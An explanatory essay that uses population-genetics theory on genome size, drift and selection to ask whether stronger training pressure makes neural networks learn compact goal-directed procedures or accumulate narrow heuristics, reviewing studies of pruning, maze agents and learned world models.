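# Does stronger optimization pressure make neural networks pursue goals compactly or accumulate heuristics?

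## What is being asked, and in what terms?

A well-known claim in population genetics, the study of how gene frequencies change across generations, is that natural selection should keep a genome lean where it is strong compared with chance, and that surplus DNA should build up where chance dominates. Neural networks also develop through many small changes that a measure of success favours, and the question is whether a similar pattern holds for them. Stronger optimization pressure in training (more data, more varied data, a heavier penalty on complexity) might lead a network to learn one compact procedure for reaching a goal, or to accumulate rules that each work in a narrow range of situations.

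The answer matters because test scores on familiar cases cannot distinguish the two kinds of network, which can behave differently when circumstances change. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that training data often fail to single out one solution. Many settings of a network's internal numbers score equally well, but some solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In a new situation, a system with one compact goal would keep pursuing it competently, even if it were the wrong goal, while a system of local rules would do well only where an old rule happened to fit and act oddly elsewhere.

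### Genomes, selection and chance

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism, and biologists measure its length in base pairs, the paired chemical letters that make up DNA. Coding DNA carries the instructions for proteins, and the rest is non-coding. *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction* (Luiselli, Banse and colleagues, 2025) reports that genome lengths range from about 100,000 base pairs in some bacteria to more than 100 billion in some plants. Much of that variation is in DNA with no detectable effect on the organism.

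Some non-coding DNA is useful because it switches genes on and off. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, count a stretch of DNA as functional only if selection maintains it because of what it does. They divide the rest into junk DNA, which neither helps nor harms, and garbage DNA, which does some harm but persists because selection is "neither omnipotent nor instantaneous". One of their examples of junk is about 2.4 million base pairs that researchers deleted from mice. The mice matched their normal littermates in growth, reproduction and lifespan.

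A mutation is any change to the DNA, from one swapped letter to the duplication of a long stretch. Its selection coefficient, s, is the proportional change it causes in reproductive success. If s = −0.001, carriers leave on average 0.1% fewer offspring. Selection is the tendency of helpful mutations to spread and harmful ones to disappear because of their effect on reproductive success. Genetic drift is change in gene frequencies caused by chance in who reproduces, and it can spread a slightly harmful mutation to a whole population.

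How much drift a population undergoes depends on its effective population size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised population in which chance would change gene frequencies as fast as it does in the real one. *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* traces the concept to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1931. Ne is usually well below the head count. If 10 bulls father all the calves of 490 cows, the standard formula for unequal numbers of the sexes (4 × males × females ÷ total) gives this herd of 500 an Ne of about 39. *Non-coding RNA* reports that human Ne has been about 10,000 through most of human history.

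The drift barrier is the effect size, roughly 1/Ne, below which selection cannot reliably favour or remove a mutation. In humans, where the barrier is about 0.0001, a mutation with s = −0.00001 drifts almost as if it were harmless. In a microbe with an Ne of 100 million, the barrier is 0.00000001, and selection removes the same mutation efficiently. Junk can therefore become garbage when Ne rises, even if the DNA doesn't change. According to the mutational hazard hypothesis, surplus DNA is slightly harmful because it can mutate into something damaging, so genomes accumulate it where Ne is small. In the opposite process, streamlining, selection against surplus DNA shrinks the genome.

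### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that connect simple units called neurons. Training begins with a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights together. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the step size. Computing the slope over all the data would be slow, so each step uses a small random sample, called a batch. The random error from this sampling is called gradient noise. It resembles drift, but how far the resemblance goes needs a separate argument.

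Regularization is any addition to training that discourages complexity. Its most common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.01%, a weight that the loss never pushes back up halves in about 7,000 steps, so weights stay large only where that helps reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the network acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely, so no one has to supply the correct action.

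One measure of a network's compactness is the size of its circuits, which are sets of weights that together perform one identifiable computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared ordinary transformers, the design behind current language models, with transformers whose weights are mostly zero. At comparable loss, the smallest circuits sufficient for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. Another measure is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when more of the nearby weight settings perform almost as well.

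### Heuristics and goals

A heuristic is a simple learned rule that works in some contexts and doesn't represent a goal. The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* gives examples such as a lookup from the Eiffel Tower to Paris and a rule that adds to the evidence for "dog" when both dog ears and a dog snout are present. Goal-directed structure is internal machinery that represents an outcome and chooses actions by whether they lead to it.

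It is harder to tell whether a system has such structure than the definition suggests. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a behavioural definition under which a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its actions well. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese in a maze then counts as seeking cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random fits the hypothesis as well as any other. Behaviour also cannot easily show whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard find problems with attempts to infer goals from a network's internal states too, and they conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. This is a stronger objection to a universal scale than to comparing two networks on one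 narrow task, where an experimenter can alter the internal representation of the outcome and see whether the actions change to match.

Heuristics and goal-directed structure are the ends of a continuum, because planning can itself be built from heuristics. The bag-of-heuristics essay makes this point and concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since a large enough bag of heuristics can imitate anything. The useful differences are of degree: how many rules a network needs, how widely each applies, and whether the rules share a representation of the outcome.

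Real systems do fall in between. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in small grid mazes. The researchers could decode a coarse map and multi-step plans from the model's internal activity, and rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the door was removed and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. The agent appears to combine planning with a local habit of going for keys.

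### Two kinds of clutter

Clutter in a genome or a network is either unused material, which contributes nothing to performance, or working special cases, which improve performance only in a narrow range of situations. One system can contain both. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the OPT family of models. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never activated. The same model had 5,351 neurons that each responded to a handful of tokens, typically variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools".

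The two are hard to tell apart because a special case looks unused until its situation comes up. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of their silent neurons may correspond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the sample. Yeast genes can look unused for the same reason. Most of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are not essential under any given growth condition, but *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering* describes a screen in which 97% of genes were necessary for optimal growth under at least one condition.

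Studies of pruning, the removal of parts from a trained network, have repeatedly found that parts that seem unnecessary on one test can matter on another. In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) could remove up to 14% of a model's weights, smallest first, without hurting its performance on a set of exam questions when the prompt included five worked examples. The same pruning did hurt performance when the prompt had no examples. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) switched off 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier words. They chose heads that were not needed for a standard text-prediction test, and the model's score on that test improved slightly, but the number of training passages it could recite fell by 91.5%.

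"Lean" can therefore mean free of unused parts, free of working special cases, or both, and pressure to reduce one may do nothing to reduce the other. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes training with a penalty on neuron activity. At the recommended setting, more than 30% of neurons stayed inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and heavier penalties left more inactive. The network used its neurons more sparingly but also accumulated neurons it didn't use.

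The distinction also weakens the genome analogy. Theories of surplus DNA are about unused material, whereas the worry about networks is mostly about special cases that each help a little. More effective selection might preserve these special cases, since it can act on smaller benefits.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose two versions of a robot fetch goods from twenty shelves. The first has a separate rule for each shelf, which is a fixed list of moves such as "forward four, left, forward two" for shelf 7. The second has one general route-finder, which stores a map of the floor and searches for a path to the requested shelf. On an ordinary working day, both versions fetch everything.

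The rules and the route-finder need different amounts of storage. Suppose, for illustration, that each shelf's rule takes 12 numbers to store, while the route-finder takes 150 for its search machinery plus 2 for the position of each shelf. With ten shelves, the rules take 120 numbers and the route-finder takes 170. The totals are equal at fifteen shelves, and with twenty the rules take 240 and the route-finder takes 190. A general procedure needs a large amount of storage to begin with but little for each added case, so it is more compact only when there are enough different cases. It also has to compute a path on every trip, which a fixed rule does not.

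Now suppose the staff move shelf 7 into the aisle that leads to shelf 12. The rule-based robot goes to the old spot when sent to shelf 7, and runs into shelf 7 when sent to shelf 12. Its other eighteen rules still work if their paths avoid that aisle. One correction to the route-finder's map fixes every affected route, so it can still reach all twenty shelves. But a fault in its search can spoil every trip, and if its destination is wrong, it will drive efficiently around every obstacle to the wrong place.

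Both kinds of clutter can appear in either robot. A leftover rule for a scrapped shelf in the thirteenth aisle is unused material, while the rule for shelf 7 is a working special case. A robot with twenty rules, all in use, is lean in the sense that it contains nothing unused. A route-finder with a dozen unused rules has no working special cases but is still cluttered.

Researchers have run something close to the shelf test on robot arms. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks in which a model receives camera images and a written instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the performance of models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time nearly collapsed when objects changed position. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, attribute this to the training data, which demonstrate each task 50 times in almost the same layout. They generated over 130,000 demonstrations with objects and fixtures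 in varied positions, and gave their model an explicit list of object positions. On tests that changed positions or tasks, it averaged 55% success, against at most 11% for six earlier models. On a set of familiar tasks, shuffling the position list while leaving the camera images correct cut success from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the model was using the list. But Singh and Kanjilal built the list into the model, so the result doesn't show whether a network would form one from varied data alone.

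Networks that learned to give taxi directions in Manhattan are a closer parallel to the route-finder. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained some on shortest routes and others on random walks through the streets. The shortest-route network produced valid trips 99% of the time. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut that to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid trips 97% of the time when half its turns were random. The researchers still judged that none of the networks had recovered the street map, because the maps they reconstructed from the networks' outputs were incoherent.

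Examining the networks' internals changed the conclusion about one of them. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could reliably read the taxi's current position for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network, but for only 12.7% in the shortest-route network. The random-walk network also had what they call a goal compass, an internal signal for the direction of the destination. With this signal disabled, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. Size does not explain the contrast, since a network of the same dimensions trained on slightly varied shortest routes reached only 17.1%, although it was trained on less data. The shortest-route networks also had a working goal compass but no usable map of the streets between the taxi and its destination, which puts them partway along the continuum between rules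 and route-finder.

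## Why should stronger selection make genomes leaner?

The argument that strong selection keeps genomes lean starts with a new mutation's chance of fixation, which means spreading to every member of a population. Surplus DNA first appears in one individual, for example when a copying error duplicates part of its genome. Most such additions soon die out. Over time, a species' genome grows or shrinks depending on which additions and deletions reach fixation.

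### The probability of fixation

Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, treated a mutation's frequency, x, as a quantity that changes in small, partly random steps. The simplest case is a haploid population, whose members carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do. Selection then changes x by an average of s·x(1 − x) per generation, and drift adds a random change with variance x(1 − x)/Ne. Dividing the average change by the variance gives Ne·s, whatever the value of x. The balance between selection and chance therefore depends on the product of Ne and s, so a tenfold larger Ne shifts it as much as a tenfold larger s.

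A new mutation starts in one of N individuals, so its initial frequency is 1/N. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give its probability of fixation, φ, as

φ ≈ (1 − e^(−2Ne·s/N)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s))

where N is the head count and e is about 2.718. If s is zero, φ is 1/N, because each of the N copies of a gene has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of all later copies. A helpful or harmful mutation has almost the same chance if Ne·s is close to zero. If Ne·s is well above 1, φ is about 2s·Ne/N. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 1% then has only a 2% chance of fixation even when Ne equals N, mainly because it starts in a single individual, which has a roughly 37% chance of passing on no copies at all. If Ne·s is well below −1, φ is practically zero.

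Selection thus governs a mutation's fate only when the absolute value of Ne·s is well above 1. Joshi and colleagues place the crossover at s = 1/(2Ne), half the rough drift-barrier value of 1/Ne, but the transition is so gradual that a factor of two matters little. They also show that the formula can fail when a mutation changes the size of the whole population. For example, if a mutation makes a microbe release a substance that helps all its neighbours, the population may grow as the mutation spreads, and fixation can become much more likely than the formula predicts.

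The geneticist Tomoko Ohta built the nearly neutral theory on this dependence on population size. Bobay and Ochman (2017), in *The Evolution of Bacterial Genome Architecture*, note that population size makes no difference when a mutation is lethal or has no effect, but matters for everything in between, which in bacteria is the vast majority of the genome.

### A surplus stretch of DNA in two populations

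Suppose a surplus stretch of DNA has an s of −0.000001, so that its carriers leave one fewer offspring per million, and that Ne equals N. In a haploid population of 10,000, 2Ne·s is −0.02, and the stretch is 99% as likely to reach fixation as a neutral mutation. In a population of 100 million, 2Ne·s is −200, and the stretch is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral mutation. Selection therefore has almost no effect on the stretch in the small population but effectively prevents it from reaching fixation in the large one.

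A neutral mutation is the right standard of comparison because larger populations also produce more mutations. Doubling N doubles the number of new neutral mutations per generation but halves each one's chance of fixation, so neutral DNA accumulates at the same rate in populations of every size. Dividing a mutation's chance of fixation by that of a neutral mutation therefore shows how much selection slows or speeds up accumulation. The table gives this ratio for the surplus stretch and for a mutation with an equally small benefit.

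| Ne | Harmful, s = −0.000001 | Helpful, s = +0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 1 million | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 0.00000004 | 20 |
| 100 million | practically 0 | 200 |

The harmful stretch has something close to a threshold. A tenfold increase from 10,000 hardly affects its accumulation, while a tenfold increase from 1 million almost stops it. Lynch (2011), in *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, argues that many features of genomes should show such a threshold, and that a test for a steady trend across species can miss it. But a whole genome contains stretches that are harmful to many different degrees, each with its own threshold, so its total length could change more smoothly than any one part.

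### The cost of DNA that does nothing

This calculation holds only if surplus DNA is at least slightly harmful. If s were zero, even an enormous population would accumulate surplus DNA at the neutral rate. Lynch objects when other biologists call the mutational hazard hypothesis a neutral model, because its central assumption is that surplus DNA is harmful.

Introns give mutations more ways to disable a gene. They are non-coding stretches inside genes, and the cell has to cut them out of its working copy of the gene before it can make a protein. Lynch and Conery (2003), in *The Origins of Genome Complexity*, estimate that correct cutting depends on 10 to 30 specific base pairs. A mutation in any of them can disable the gene. If u is the mutation rate per base pair per generation, an intron therefore reduces reproductive success by at least 10 to 30 times u. Even if the intron does not harm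 its carrier, some of the carrier's descendants will inherit a broken gene.

Surplus DNA between genes can do harm in a similar way. Luiselli and colleagues modelled large structural mutations, which delete or duplicate long stretches of a genome. A deletion that starts in useless DNA can extend into a gene, and each surplus base pair adds a place where such a deletion can start. In their model, k surplus base pairs have a selection coefficient of about −2kμ, where μ is the rate per base pair of each of the two kinds of mutation. If μ is 10⁻¹⁰, 5,000 surplus base pairs have an s of −0.000001, the value in the table.

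The mutation rate (μ) determines how harmful surplus DNA is, and the effective population size (Ne) determines how small a harm selection can act on. In the model of Luiselli and colleagues, Ne·s is about −2k·Ne·μ, so doubling the mutation rate has the same effect on Ne·s as doubling the population. A higher mutation rate should therefore make a genome leaner, provided the population is large enough for selection to respond.

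However, Ne and the mutation rate tend to move in opposite directions. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* applies the drift barrier to the mutation rate. A gene variant that causes a few extra mutations per generation is slightly harmful, and selection removes it more reliably in a large population. Species with a large Ne should therefore evolve lower mutation rates. Large animals also go through more cell divisions between generations, and each division can introduce mutations.

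Lynch and Conery's figures show how much this narrows the differences between species. They use an average of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per base pair per cell division and about 100 divisions per generation in vertebrates. Ne·u is therefore about 0.0002 for a vertebrate with an Ne of 10,000, and about 0.02 for a microbe with an Ne of 100 million and one division per generation. The microbe's Ne is 10,000 times larger, but its Ne·u is only 100 times larger. If an intron's selective disadvantage is 10 to 30 times u, Ne·s is between −0.2 and −0.7 in the microbe, which is still on the drift side of the barrier. Introns would reach fixation there roughly half to four-fifths as often as neutral mutations. Selection would reliably exclude them only if the population were larger or the disadvantage greater. Lynch and Conery do expect a greater disadvantage, because their minimum leaves out small insertions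 and deletions, which can also disrupt the cutting.

### Why genomes don't shrink to nothing but genes

Selection against surplus DNA counteracts a tendency for genomes to grow. Luiselli and colleagues illustrate this tendency with a genome made entirely of genes, where a base pair can be inserted harmlessly between two genes but none can be removed without damage. In their model, if a genome has 2,000 genes totalling 1 million base pairs, plus 100,000 non-coding base pairs, a random deletion is harmless only about 9% as often as a random duplication.

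Harmless additions therefore outnumber harmless deletions at first, and the genome grows. As non-coding DNA accumulates, more deletions are harmless, and selection slightly favours them because a shorter genome is safer for later generations. Growth stops when deletions offset additions. A larger Ne·μ strengthens this selection, so the non-coding share settles at a lower level. The result depends on large structural mutations. When the researchers included only insertions and deletions of fewer than 50 base pairs, with no strong bias toward deletion, the non-coding part grew without limit.

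### Streamlining in the open ocean

In the streamlining theory, surplus DNA is a more immediate disadvantage. A cell needs energy and nutrients to copy its DNA, so a bacterium with less DNA can reproduce using less of both, which helps it in nutrient-poor water. According to *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, selection then favours smaller genomes directly, especially in very large populations, where drift is negligible. *Streamlined and Abundant Bacterioplankton Thrive in Functional Cohorts* adds that the small cells that often accompany small genomes have more surface for their volume, which helps non-swimming bacteria take up food.

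Marine bacteria are the standard example. Bobay and Ochman describe genomes of about 1.5 million base pairs in which the median gap between genes is only 3 base pairs. If selection made these genomes lean, it must have acted on very small differences in resource use. If DNA used 1% of such a cell's resources, and growth fell in proportion to any extra use, 5,000 surplus base pairs would have an s of about −0.00003, about thirty times the disadvantage from the hazard in the earlier example. A single surplus base pair would have an s of about −0.000000007, which selection could act on reliably only in a population of around a billion. Researchers disagree about whether *Prochlorococcus*, an abundant marine bacterium, had populations that large when its genome shrank. *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus* (Zhang, Hellweger and Luo, 2024) links its early genome reduction to an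 unusually low Ne.

The two theories can both be true, but they predict that different factors matter besides population size. The mutational hazard of extra DNA rises with the mutation rate, while the burden of supplying material to build it depends on how scarce nutrients are and would exist even if DNA never mutated.

### How drift can shrink a genome

Where selection is weak, a genome changes in whichever direction mutation pushes it, so weak selection does not always produce large genomes. Lynch expects genomes to expand under drift in animals and plants, where insertions predominate, largely because of mobile elements (stretches of DNA that can copy or move themselves to new places in the genome). In bacteria, mutation deletes more DNA than it inserts. Bobay and Ochman report that single strains in laboratory culture have lost up to 5% of their genomes through large deletions. A bacterial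 genome under weak selection should therefore shrink, and it can lose useful genes along with surplus DNA.

They propose that this happened to endosymbionts, bacteria that live inside another organism's cells. *Buchnera*, for example, lives in aphids. The host provides many nutrients, so some of the bacterium's genes become redundant. Only a few bacteria pass from mother to offspring, which lowers Ne and lets slightly harmful mutations reach fixation. Some of those mutations disable genes that were still useful, and deletions gradually remove what is left of them. *Buchnera* has an estimated Ne of about 1 million, among the lowest known for bacteria. According to the table, at that Ne the loss of a gene that raises fitness by one part in a million would reach fixation 31% as often as a neutral mutation.

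A genome can gain clutter before it shrinks. Most bacteria have fewer than ten insertion sequences, a simple kind of mobile element, but several that recently became pathogens, such as *Shigella*, have hundreds. Other bacteria that have moved into hosts have many disabled genes. In bacteria that have lived with their hosts for a long time, deletions have removed most of this material, and endosymbionts that can no longer live alone have the smallest genomes of any cellular organism. So a very short genome can result from extremely effective selection, as in some ocean bacteria, or from weak selection, as in some bacteria that live inside insects.

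Bacterial species with smaller populations generally have smaller genomes, and biologists disagree about whether this supports the mutational hazard hypothesis. Bobay and Ochman think it contradicts the hypothesis. Lynch thinks it strongly supports it, because the theory predicts change in the direction of the mutational bias. They largely agree on the mechanism, so the dispute is mostly about what the hypothesis includes. Lynch's version is more complete, but it makes a testable prediction about genome length only if researchers measure the bias independently, since otherwise either growth or shrinkage could count as support.

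Part of the conflict also disappears if we measure the non-coding share of a genome instead of its total length. In the model of Luiselli and colleagues, this share falls as Ne·μ rises, whatever the mutational bias. A bias toward deletion lowers the share at every value of Ne·μ and limits it even when selection is very weak. Total length is a poorer guide to leanness because losing useful genes also shortens the genome.

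### What large populations keep

The calculation for surplus DNA also applies to the loss of useful genes. If a gene raises reproductive success by one part in a million, a mutation that destroys it has an s of −0.000001. In a population of 10,000, that mutation reaches fixation 99% as often as a neutral one, so the gene decays almost as if it were useless. Selection preserves the gene in a population of 100 million. The larger population also gains such genes more easily, because a new mutation with this benefit reaches fixation 200 times as often as a neutral one.

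Selection can therefore make many fine adjustments in large populations that it can't make in small ones, according to lecture slides from ICTS, a theoretical-science institute in India. In a possible example from *Half a Century of Controversy*, the DNA that controls when genes are active tends to persist in rodents but decays quickly in primates, which have smaller populations.

Some genes have a small average effect because they are useful only occasionally. If a gene raises reproductive success by 1% in one generation out of every 10,000, its average benefit is one part in a million. A population of 100 million should keep it, while a population of 10,000 would probably lose it. But Kimura found that even a very large population can lose a gene that helps on average if the gene's effect varies randomly between generations and the variance is more than twice the average. Here the variance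 is only about a hundredth of the average, so the large population should still keep the gene.

Stronger selection should therefore remove unused material but preserve working special cases. In bacteria, most variation in genome size comes from accessory genes, which only some strains of a species have and which probably help in particular environments. Bobay and Ochman note that species with larger populations have more accessory genes. More effective selection may not be the only reason, since a large population probably also encounters more varied conditions and more competition. Simulations can separate these influences, and in those reported in *Genome Streamlining*, larger populations lost non-coding DNA but kept their coding DNA.

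Small populations can also accumulate working genes without any new benefit. After a gene duplicates, each copy may lose a different part of the original function through mutation. Neither copy can then do the whole job, so selection keeps both, and the species needs two genes to do the work one did before. Lynch and Conery argue that this is more likely in small populations, because in a large one a duplicate takes so long to spread to every member that further mutations usually disable one copy completely first.

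## Do living species with larger populations have leaner genomes?

In the first broad comparison of living species, Lynch and Conery collected data on about 30 species, from bacteria to mammals, and found what seemed to be a clear pattern of longer genomes in smaller populations. They could not observe Ne over the thousands of generations that matter, so they used a proxy based on silent sites, the positions in a gene where a change leaves the protein the same. Selection has little effect on such changes, so mutation adds them and drift removes them. In a species with two copies of each gene, two randomly chosen copies should differ at a fraction 4Ne·u of their silent sites, where u is the mutation rate. For example, if they differ at 0.2% of these sites, Ne·u is 0.0005.

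By this measure, vertebrates had the lowest Ne·u, between about 0.0003 and 0.001, and most of the bacteria were above 0.025. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, Ne·u accounted for 66% of the variation in genome size. Some features also changed abruptly, as the theory predicts. Introns were very rare in genomes shorter than about 10 million base pairs, but in longer genomes their number approached seven per gene.

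Lynch and Conery acknowledged that silent differences reflect only about the last 4Ne generations, while genomes took much longer to reach their present form. Also, most of their single-celled species were pathogens, whose Ne may depend on their hosts' population size.

### The problem of shared ancestry

Related species resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits, but a simple correlation counts each species as independent evidence. Whitney and Garland (2010), in *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, illustrate the problem with eight imaginary species in two groups of four. Across all eight, two traits rise together, with an r² (the share of variation in one trait that the other accounts for) of 0.62. But within each group, one trait falls as the other rises. The overall trend comes from a single event, when the ancestors of the two groups diverged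 in both traits.

The standard correction compares differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. It takes the difference between the two closest relatives, replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, and repeats this down to the root of the family tree. Eight species give seven differences, each from a separate stretch of evolution, so the ancient split counts only once. In the imaginary example, r² falls to 0.01.

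Whitney and Garland applied this correction to 29 of Lynch and Conery's species. Before the correction, a tenfold increase in Ne·u was associated with a genome about 15 times smaller. Afterward, the same increase was associated with a genome only about half as large, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about one time in seven. The links with gene number, introns and mobile elements also lost statistical significance. All the trends still pointed in the predicted direction, and Whitney and Garland accepted that the sample might be too small to detect a real effect.

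Lynch replied that the correction was inappropriate. Silent differences are replaced within a few times Ne generations, so humans and mice cannot have inherited theirs from a common ancestor. Subtracting one noisy estimate from another also leaves a large share of noise. Finally, the correction mostly compares species on the same side of a threshold, where the theory predicts no trend.

Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011), in *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, tested the first objection and found that related species have similar values of Ne·u. Species inherit traits that affect Ne, such as body size and mating system, even though they don't inherit their silent differences from a distant ancestor. Whitney and colleagues also pointed out that Lynch and Conery had fitted a straight line to genome size, not a threshold. A threshold is more plausible for introns, but only two of the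 15 species with intron data were above it, too few for a test by any method. *Multivariate analysis of genomic variables, effective population size, and mutation rate* reports some correlation between Ne·u and intron number after correction.

The reanalysis's correction requires a length for every branch of the family tree, and with 29 species the result depends heavily on the lengths chosen. Whitney and colleagues preferred to make all branches equal because those models fitted best, but Lynch considered that choice arbitrary. When they used lengths based on fossils or RNA instead, a flexible model that estimates how much ancestry matters put ancestry's influence at zero and left r² above 0.6. The reanalysis therefore undermined the original evidence but did not show that Ne has no effect.

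### Larger samples and other proxies

*Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* (Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy, 2021) compared 199 mammal species, estimating each one's population by multiplying its population density by the area of its range. Even before correction for ancestry, the correlation between population size and genome size was almost zero (0.0006 on a scale from −1 to 1). In 18 genera the more numerous species tended to have larger genomes, and in 10 they tended to have smaller ones. Some uncorrected models that allowed for body mass did show the predicted link between larger populations and smaller genomes, but it lost significance after correction for ancestry.

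Head count is a poor proxy for Ne. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, used the same method to estimate head counts for 50 eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus. A tenfold larger head count went with an Ne only 1.23 times larger. At that rate, even a thousandfold difference in head count would not double Ne. The mammal result is therefore good evidence that head count does not predict genome size, but much weaker evidence that Ne does not.

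In *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025) used a proxy that reflects a longer period. This proxy, dN/dS, is the rate at which protein-changing mutations reached fixation divided by the rate for silent mutations. Many protein changes are slightly harmful, so dN/dS should be higher where drift is stronger. As expected, it was higher in large and long-lived animals, which tend to have small populations.

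The sample contained 807 species: 260 birds, 189 insects, 182 mammals, 148 ray-finned fishes and 28 molluscs. Before correction, dN/dS accounted for 27.5% of the variation in genome size among the 785 species with both measurements, and the relation was highly significant. After correction, it accounted for 0.1% and was not significant.

The raw correlation came from differences between the main groups. Mammals have small populations on average and the largest genomes in the sample, while insects tend to have large populations and small genomes. A line through all the species therefore slopes in the predicted direction. But within mammals and within insects, species with a higher dN/dS did not have larger genomes. Mammals and insects differ in so many other ways that the contrast between them is weak evidence about the influence of Ne.

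The correlation between genome size and the amount of DNA in mobile elements remained highly significant after the correction. This DNA accounted for 75% of the variation in genome size before the correction and 42% after it, though the two percentages are not strictly comparable because the models measure variation differently. Marino and colleagues could thus detect what made genomes large, but they found no consistent link between the amount of this DNA and drift. Fishes showed weak signs of the predicted relation, and mammals showed signs of the opposite one.

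However, the correction can hide a real cause that acted only once. If Ne fell early in the history of mammals and their genomes grew as a result, almost every living mammal would have inherited a larger genome, but the corrected analysis would count this as one event. With data from living species, it is hard to distinguish such a cause from a coincidence.

Lynch also objects to the use of dN/dS. He argues that the mutational hazard hypothesis is about Ne·u, and sees no reason why dN/dS should track it. Marino and colleagues accept that they did not allow for differences between species in how hazardous extra DNA is. Salamanders, for example, have enormous genomes that small populations do not explain. Their DNA appears to change slowly and to undergo few of the deletions that repeated sequences can cause, so extra DNA may harm them less than it harms other animals.

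Lewin and Eyre-Walker separated Ne from the mutation rate. They took silent and genome-wide differences within species from earlier studies and divided them by mutation rates measured directly by sequencing parents and their offspring or laboratory lines. Their estimates of Ne for 120 eukaryotes ranged from 12,500 in the green monkey to 88.3 million in the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*. Among the 63 animals and plants for which they had genome sizes, Ne accounted for 53% of the variation in genome size before correction and 2% after it, and the corrected relation was not significant.

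This is the most direct test of whether Ne itself predicts genome size, but it is a less direct test of Lynch's version of the theory, in which the mutation rate also matters. The estimates also cover a short period. For a mammal with the median Ne of 61,000 and a generation of, say, five years, 4Ne generations is about 1.2 million years, whereas Lynch estimates that large changes in genome structure take tens to hundreds of millions of years.

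Lewin and Eyre-Walker found no effect on genome size, but they did find support for the basic mechanism, that selection is more effective in larger populations. When they controlled for whether species reproduce sexually, those with a higher Ne had fewer protein-changing variants relative to silent ones. Ne and mode of reproduction together accounted for 26% of the variation in this ratio.

### Closely related species

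Comparisons within narrow groups avoid some of these problems because the species share most of their biology, and some of these comparisons support the theory. Lefébure and colleagues (2017) studied asellid isopods, small crustaceans related to woodlice. According to Roddy and colleagues, the isopod researchers first used habitat as a proxy for population size and found no correlation with genome size, but a second proxy, the rate of protein evolution, did correlate. Roddy and colleagues give this result less weight because the second proxy was adopted after the fact, and trying several proxies raises the odds of a chance correlation. They add that some lineages may change faster in every respect, which would link rapid protein evolution to changes in genome size without drift causing both.

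Marino and colleagues list other positive results. Smaller Ne was associated with larger genomes and more mobile elements among fruit fly species, killifishes, and even populations of a single fruit fly species, *Drosophila suzukii*. In *Anolis* lizards, how readily mobile elements reached fixation varied with population size.

Georgia Tech's *Fishing for the Origins of Genome Complexity* (2005) reported that the university's biologists had found support for Lynch and Conery's hypothesis in fishes. Whitney and Garland describe the study as an analysis of 33 ray-finned fishes that corrected for ancestry and still found larger genomes where Ne was smaller. But Gregory and Witt argued in 2008 that the larger genomes and smaller Ne had separate causes. Some fish populations had crashed during the ice ages, some lineages had duplicated their whole genomes, and the two happened to coincide in the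 sample. An analysis of 205 seed plants that also corrected for ancestry found no relation between genome size and Ne.

Marino and colleagues cite five studies of narrow groups that support an effect of Ne and five that don't. They suggest that drift lets mobile elements accumulate for a while, but that other processes obscure the effect over longer periods. Species evolve different ways of silencing mobile elements, and large deletions can remove them. Birds, for example, may have kept their genomes small by losing old DNA about as fast as mobile elements added more. Their explanation would reconcile the conflicting results, but they proposed it after the results were known. A better test would follow the same lineages over short and long periods.

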